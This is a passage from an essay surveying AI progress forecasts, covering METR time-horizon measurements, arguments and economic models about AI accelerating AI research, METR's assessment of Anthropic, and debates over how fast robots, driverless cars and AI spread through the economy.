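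In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. On work that employees gave to AI, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the models' scores on the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times longer. The *AI 2027* forecast was off by a factor of more than 100.

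These ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam compared the companies' data with projections, not with METR's direct measurements of the same models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks can't be done as stated, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for GPT-5, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of about 5.5.

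But a large gap would remain, which is consistent with Hong's finding that even the two models at the top of the Epoch index fell short of the standard for an employee. The gap's effect on forecasts depends on how fast performance improves on the tests and in real work. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, so if both improved equally quickly, real work would lag the tests by about 18 months at the latest rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the difference in growth rates lasts, the lag will keep growing.

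### Measuring the longest tasks

To measure an AI's horizon, METR needs tasks the AI can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026 few of the latter remained, and METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated. The shortage is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

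With so few hard tasks, the choice of curve also matters more. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, explained that the standard curve is very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. One surprising failure flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also reported that fixing a single error in the fitting procedure had already lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

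The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and used estimates for the others. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or between four and eight months of progress.

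Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious. If METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, the recorded times would be too short, especially for the longest tasks, and the true horizon would be rising faster than the chart shows. If experts tend to overestimate how long the longest tasks take, the horizon would be rising more slowly than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for the first error without more data from METR. Timing more people would help with both, but four attempts at a single month-long task would take nearly 670 hours of skilled work.

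## AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend works only if the causes of progress stay much the same. They would change if AI took over a growing share of AI research, because each better system would then help people produce the next one sooner. Some forecasters expect this feedback to take AI far past human ability within a few years, but others expect it to fade.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

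In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine that would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the century.

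His argument shows that the machine could improve on its designers' work, but not by how much. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, fifty generations multiply intelligence by about 117. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity made the missing premise explicit. It uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than any person and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Unless something prevents it:

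1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a 10% gain keeps producing further 10% gains. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Their design abilities may have differed fairly little, but Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Chalmers conceded that the thesis would fail if returns diminished, or if more intelligent systems weren't better designers.

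### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replied that growth which keeps accelerating over many generations would be extraordinary, and that its proponents had offered too little evidence for it. He thought growth was more likely to slow down, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers kept doubling chip density about every two years, but Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling eventually took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

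Research also has bottlenecks. If experiments take a fifth of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, doing everything else instantly would make the project only five times as fast. Thorstad added that hardware will run into physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear improvement at tasks such as chess.

These objections have partial answers. The evidence about chips comes from an industry where people did the research, and a company can hire only so many people. It can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. If better AI adds research labor faster than ideas get harder to find, progress can still accelerate. Bottlenecks limit the size of a speedup, but even a fivefold speedup would fit five years of progress into one year. Physical limits may lie far above the human level, since the brain runs on only about 20 watts.

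Whether improvement at chess counts as linear depends on the scale. On the usual rating system, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers's argument also depends on the scale, because "proportionate" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a unit of intelligence. Thorstad was right that neither Good nor Chalmers gave much evidence that the gains would continue. Economists have since restated the question using quantities that companies could measure.

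### The feedback loop as an equation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the way AI speeds up AI research as a loop. Better algorithms let a company train a more capable AI with the same compute, and that AI helps the company find further improvements faster. The model also includes a shorter loop that doesn't involve AI's help, in which existing algorithms affect how easy it is to find the next improvement. Researchers can build on earlier ideas, but they have already used up the easy ones.

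The strength of each link in a loop is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. If a 1% rise in AI capability makes discovery 0.5% faster, that link has an elasticity of 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a path, and separate paths add up. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

direct effect of algorithms on discovery + (effect of capability on discovery × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

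The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers must then discover twice as much each year to keep the percentage growth rate the same. If they discover less, the rate falls. The table shows two invented cases.

| | Fading | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of algorithms on discovery | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect of capability on discovery | 0.5 | 0.9 |
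| Effect of algorithms on capability | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total | 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12 |
| Growth rate after algorithms double in efficiency | 13% lower | 9% higher |
| Length of the eleventh doubling, compared with the first | 4 times as long | Less than half as long |

Both cases assume that the company adds no researchers or chips, and they differ only in how much AI helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues call the second case self-sustaining acceleration, because progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. In the first case, progress could still be fast if the company did keep adding researchers and chips, as AI companies have done for years.

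This form also avoids the problem of units. Measuring capability on a different scale changes the links on either side of it in opposite directions, so their product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues' work provides evidence about the direct effect, which is well below one in industries from farming to chips. Thorstad's point about ideas is therefore correct for the direct effect alone, and the dispute is over whether AI's contribution is large enough to bring the total to one.

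### How strong the loop is

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They worked out how much more research effort each additional index point has to provide:

1. From the relationship between compute and index scores, they estimated that one more point takes algorithms about 15% more efficient.
2. Algorithmic efficiency had roughly tripled each year while research effort, meaning people and compute together, had also roughly tripled. So 15% more efficiency has required about 15% more effort.
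3. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which leaves the loop short of the threshold.

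The researchers think even 9% is too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains and labor is only one input to research. But they think the return per point has been rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average since early 2025 would therefore hide a recent increase.

The threshold is very uncertain because it depends on the estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, as Epoch AI has guessed for methods that include reinforcement learning, and research effort still only triples, the same calculation puts the threshold at about 7%, so the reported 9% would be enough. The calibration suggests that the loop was close to the threshold, whether above or below it.

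### Where the loop could weaken

Elasticities can change, and several bottlenecks could reduce them as AI improves. The most immediate is compute for experiments. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. Having ten times as many ideas helps little if researchers can test only as many as before. AI systems that do research also need compute to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and a share can't keep growing at that rate.

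Other limits come from training. More capable models may require data that nobody has collected. If the best algorithms help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, companies will also need larger training runs to benefit from them.

Human judgment could be a bottleneck if AI carries out experiments well but chooses them badly. In Anthropic's comparisons with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research, Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. Making a single decision is easier than setting a project's direction for a year, so researchers' judgment may remain valuable for longer than these figures suggest.

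Uneven help could also produce only a brief acceleration in progress. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one stage a hundred times as efficient but can't improve the other. Total compute falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on the first stage achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network. For the same reason, they think progress could accelerate in programming and mathematics without accelerating in most other work.

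### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

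The 1.9-fold estimate comes from comparing how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on this and evidence they couldn't publish, the researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

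Adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. Adding models from other developers lowered it to 1.4. METR's staff thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The staff guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the staff found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

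In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two to define dramatic acceleration. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

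### How much of the speedup comes from AI

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the withheld evidence.

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra widens this to between two and three times because the size of the speedup is uncertain.
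2. Discovering better algorithms takes labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and compute for experiments stays on its old trend, labor has to rise by the square of the speedup, or between four and nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required increase keeps growing. After several months, it may be about tenfold.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated a roughly twelvefold gain from the latest internal model, close to Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. In a survey of technical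 workers by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds even a sevenfold gain implausible, calculating that it would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep using the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this means researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the latest models, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. That estimate leaves out any help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2, but the omission matters little for explaining a speedup that began only two months before GPT-5.2 came out.

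Tadepalli's other explanation is faster growth in the compute used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Some of the speedup that seems to come from AI could therefore come from additional experimental compute.

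The timing suggests that Anthropic's progress may instead have sped up because the company began to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year after OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, Nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models did not speed up like this until late 2025. A later start would also explain why the speedup shrinks to 1.4 when METR's staff include other companies, whose earlier acceleration is already part of the baseline.

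METR's staff saw evidence that these critics haven't seen, and they allowed for other causes in late 2025. Their view that AI is now the main cause deserves some weight, but the public data fit a mixture of AI, reinforcement learning and experimental compute about as well.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, had modeled this feedback before METR's assessment appeared. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

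They had forecast this from METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. They now preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so in the simple version of the method they subtracted 1 and assumed the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. These would take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

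After also considering other evidence, the three authors gave median dates of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Their ranges were wide, with Lifland's 90th percentile at 2070.

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts sharply earlier. It translated METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI by attributing to AI 80% of an increase of 0.9, or about 0.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The speedup also came about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

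They now focused on a more demanding target, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors expected it to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

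Most of their methods agreed on the year:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the old model with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
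| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because nearly every method uses data about Anthropic, often from its staff. To get the earliest date, the group ran its model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. This treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of 1.3. It also relies entirely on runs that the group had considered very unlikely in August. A model that gave less than 4% probability to what seems to have happened may have the wrong structure, and selecting the runs that match won't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

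They were still right to move their dates earlier, because even half of the estimated speedup would have been more than many informed people expected. Greenblatt, according to Mowshowitz, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But predicting that a Superhuman AI Researcher will lead to AI that can do all white-collar work requires a separate argument. Tadepalli notes that METR studied progress toward automating AI research, and that people who expect a long delay between that and wider automation usually attribute it to a shortage of data about other kinds of work.

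### A doubled speed and a self-sustaining one

METR's estimate and the economists' calibration need not conflict, because they measure different things. METR estimated how fast Anthropic is progressing with all its growing resources, while the economists asked whether progress would keep accelerating if those resources stopped growing. A company could double its speed once, through a large increase in research labor, and then slow down as the easy ideas ran out. The calibration also averages over a period that began in early 2025, while most of METR's evidence comes from the past year.

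The productivity gain reported by Anthropic staff rose from about fourfold in the spring to about twelvefold in October. If models gained 7 index points in those six months, in line with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, this tripling is roughly 17% per point, just above the economists' threshold of 15%. But the threshold applies to research effort as a whole. If experiments matter as much as labor, as Cotra assumed, tripling labor raises total effort only by a factor of the square root of three, or about 8% per point. That is below the 15% threshold but slightly above the 7% threshold that follows from faster algorithmic progress.

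Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined each step of the loop and reached a similarly mixed conclusion: full automation of AI research is closer, but whether progress would then keep accelerating "could go either way". More capable models now seem to add research labor much faster than Davidson had thought. The doubling is also evidence against economists who expected a shortage of experimental compute to cancel most of the benefit, though the shortage could still come later. This second inference depends on AI labor having caused the speedup. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, the past year is weak evidence of how much labor can achieve without them.

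Anthropic has not published the figures outsiders would need to work out whether the loop at the company is above or below the threshold, so they have to rely on METR's judgment that AI is the main cause of the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and how much AI contributes to new discoveries. METR's staff saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of its bottlenecks, but Anthropic did not let them publish either, saying the information could help competitors. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving its models.

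## Physical work, suitable environments and the wider economy

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, unlike drivers, cleaners and nurses. Even office work depends on customers, regulators and colleagues. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside an AI company and still change the rest of the economy slowly. The second half of Floridi's 2019 forecast is about which physical tasks machines will be able to do, and how.

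### Complexity and difficulty

Floridi rated problems on two scales. Complexity is the amount of computing a problem takes, counted in steps and memory. Difficulty is the amount of skill it takes, especially control of the hands and body. He placed four everyday tasks on the scales:

| Task | Complexity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on a light | Low | Low |
| Tying shoelaces | Low | High |
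| Washing dishes | High | Low |
| Ironing shirts | High | High |

Floridi thought machines were superb at complex tasks and poor at difficult ones. Chess is complex but not difficult, because anyone can learn the moves in a few minutes, while football is simple but difficult. In 2017 Kasper Rorsted, the head of Adidas, said the shoe industry's biggest challenge was to create a robot that could put the lace into a shoe.

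Hans Moravec had made a similar observation in 1988, now known as Moravec's paradox. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and movement was difficult or impossible. He argued that evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and in his view it seems hard to people mainly because they are not very good at it.

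Moravec's explanation exposes a weakness in Floridi's second scale. Floridi lists washing dishes among the tasks that need fine control of the hands, but rates it as easy because almost anyone can do it. A robot at a sink would have to grip wet plates and glasses of many shapes. Washing dishes is easy for a machine only because a dishwasher doesn't have to do this.

Floridi calls this kind of solution enveloping. In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work successfully, and enveloping means redesigning an environment so that a limited machine can succeed in it. A dishwasher is a waterproof box that sprays everything inside it, so it doesn't need to see or hold a plate. Similarly, a robot doesn't have to tie a bow on Nike's 2016 shoe, which tightens itself with a sensor, a motor and cables. More capable machines need less enveloping, so Floridi's forecast does well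 where people changed the surroundings and badly where machines got better at coping with them.

### Laundry machines and household robots

Floridi doubted that homes would fill with robots like TEO, an 80-kilogram machine from Carlos III University of Madrid that could iron a shirt once someone had put it on the board. He expected box-shaped machines instead, such as Effie, meant to dry and iron clothes, and FoldiMate, meant to fold them.

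These laundry machines have done badly. The Japanese maker of Laundroid, a cabinet that folded clothes, filed for bankruptcy a month after the essay appeared. FoldiMate closed without bringing its machine to market, and Effie has not become a common appliance. FoldiMate's users would have had to clip each garment onto the machine, so they would still have done the difficult part, which is picking a shirt out of a heap and finding its shoulders. Laundroid could start from a heap, but it took several minutes per garment and had a planned price of about $16,000.

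Robots with arms have improved more. The American company Physical Intelligence trains neural networks to control robots from camera images and written instructions. In April 2025 its robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data. In November it reported that a robot trained partly by reinforcement learning had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Nobody had redesigned the home or the clothes to suit the robot, so the improvement must have come from the robot itself.

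Humanoid robots for sale to households were much less impressive. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, which cost $20,000. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with a person controlling it remotely. Floridi was still right at the end of 2025 that androids had not filled people's homes, though his boxes had not filled them either.

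Enveloping has worked much better in warehouses, another of his examples. Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, and many of them carry shelves across floors laid out for them. Amazon can spread the cost of redesigning a building over millions of parcels, whereas a household could spread the cost of adapting its home only over its own laundry.

### Driverless cars

Floridi wrote that driverless cars would become a commodity once people could adapt the environment to suit them, which he called "enveloping" it. He thought a driverless shuttle was plausible at an airport, but not a driverless school bus in his village, where the driver has to cope with country roads, snow and lost satellite signals. Driverless vehicles did come to controlled sites first. In 2011 Heathrow Airport opened a driverless pod service between a car park and a terminal, running on its own track.

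Driverless taxis then spread on city streets. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 less than two years later, according to Oh in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, so weekly rides doubled about every seven months. The service operated in six cities in February, according to Claims Journal (2026), and in 14 by September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

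These cars share the road with cyclists and human drivers on streets that cities did not rebuild for them, so much of the progress came from improving the cars themselves. The news site Parameter reports that the newest version has better laser and radar sensors, cameras that clean themselves, and software for rain and snow.

Waymo does prepare the surroundings, though less extensively than Floridi had in mind. It maps a city before offering rides there. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that moving from mapping to paid rides can take only months, but can take much longer where a city or state has no rules for driverless taxis. The cars also stay inside set areas, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo expanded these by nearly 250 square miles in October. Staff can advise a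 car remotely when it is unsure what to do. Waymo's success therefore comes from both a better machine and an envelope made up of the map, the boundary and the support team.

Freeways look easy to prepare for driverless cars because they have no crossings and almost no pedestrians. Waymo was the first company to offer driverless taxi rides on them in the United States, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. But in November 2026 California banned its cars from freeways after they had entered construction zones, and the state's regulator called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. Road crews can move a lane overnight, which can make earlier preparations out of date.

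Waymo says its cars have less than a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury as human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo Accelerates*. A car can be safer on average and still handle some situations worse than a person would. The village school bus would meet many such situations, and it has few passengers to pay for preparing it to handle them. Floridi's contrast still holds at its extremes, but ordinary streets needed less change than he suggested.

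### Software agents

Like TEO, an AI agent that operates a computer through its screen adapts to an environment designed for people. It receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and then looks at the next screenshot. When Anthropic released this ability in October 2024, its model completed 14.9% of the tasks on the original OSWorld benchmark, while people completed about 72%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a later version with different tasks, so the two models' scores don't measure the exact gain, but agents have clearly improved.

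Developers have also changed the environment. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a program to give an AI a list of its functions and the information each one needs. An agent can then move a meeting by sending the new time straight to the calendar program instead of finding the right box on a screen. OpenAI and Google adopted the standard in 2025. This form of enveloping costs far less than rebuilding a road because one connection can serve every customer. Agents still need the screen for the many older programs without such a connection.

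Neither approach guarantees reliable work. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-authored by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose two agents each process 80% of expense claims correctly. If one fails only on claims in foreign currencies, a company can give those to a person and automate the rest. If the other fails on one claim in five at random, someone has to check every claim, so that agent saves much less work.

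### The case for slow spread

Even a machine that works may create less value than its abilities suggest. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, but its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue on the site *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep rising quickly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies build products with it, people decide to use those products, and organisations and laws then change. Each stage takes time, and faster invention doesn't shorten the later ones.

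Electricity is their main precedent. Productivity figures showed little benefit for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. They had to envelop the new technology, in Floridi's sense, which took much longer than installing it.

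Kapoor and Narayanan expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem. Learning from the real world is also slow. AlphaZero could play millions of games in a few hours, but driverless cars took over two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in one company after another.

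The amount of use matters as well. A study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labor productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which follows from

gain in productivity ≈ share of hours × gain per hour

if AI made those hours 25% more productive. Now suppose AI had finished all the work in those hours instantly. At the upper figure, people could have done the same work in 96.5% of the time, which raises output per hour by only 1/0.965 − 1, or 3.6%. A far more capable model adds little until people use it for more of their work.

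### The reply from those who expect rapid change

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Kapoor and Narayanan studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital may take years to choose a sepsis tool, but a doctor can already ask a chatbot about a patient. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that AI spreads easily because it fits into existing work much as a human assistant does. It also rejects hours of use as a measure of AI's importance, since an official could get a country's tariff rates from a chatbot in a single session.

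Kapoor and Narayanan answered some of these points in a 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish giving people access to a tool from changing how those people work. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The difference between 12% and 76% suggests that these figures depend heavily on the question asked.

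The guide's figure on the use of reasoning models can support either side. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. But use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This suggests that the delay was due partly to poor product design, which a company could fix in one release, and not only to users' habits.

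More fundamentally, the AI Futures Project argues that AI itself will remove the delays. It says AI companies can automate their own research first because they face little regulation and know how to use their own products. The resulting systems could then help with obstacles elsewhere, including slow bureaucracies. The group also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that driverless cars needed may show only how inefficiently AI has learned from experience so far. It concedes that robots and factories face more barriers than office work.

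Some barriers would remain no matter how well AI learned. Waymo, for example, would still need California's permission to return to the freeways. Kapoor and Narayanan think most of the important limits are external in this way, but they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. That concession matters more now than it did in 2025, because METR has found that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before.

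### Evidence on output and jobs

Use of AI at work has grown from a low level. Surveys by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share of American working hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. They estimated that the technology could have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. That is a large effect for a product less than three years old, but far too small to have transformed the economy.

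National statistics showed a similar pattern in the spring of 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the argument that AI affects jobs slowly. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

Radiology is a well-known example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, a forecast he later withdrew. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. Radiologists do more than read scans, and faster reading may also lead doctors to order more scans.

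But averages can hide early harm to some workers. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible if companies keep their staff but hire fewer beginners. Higher interest rates and a slump in technology hiring may explain part of the American decline.

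AI's effects have been slow so far, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted, but that does not rule out a later acceleration. *AI is not normal technology* points out that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project expects the largest effects only after AI has automated AI research.

### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over AGI's effects are more about the history of technological change than about the technology itself. They distinguish transformationalists, who expect AGI to transform society, from skeptics, who doubt it will. The two camps differ on whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far back in history forecasters should look, and whether innovation tends to accelerate, hold steady or stall.

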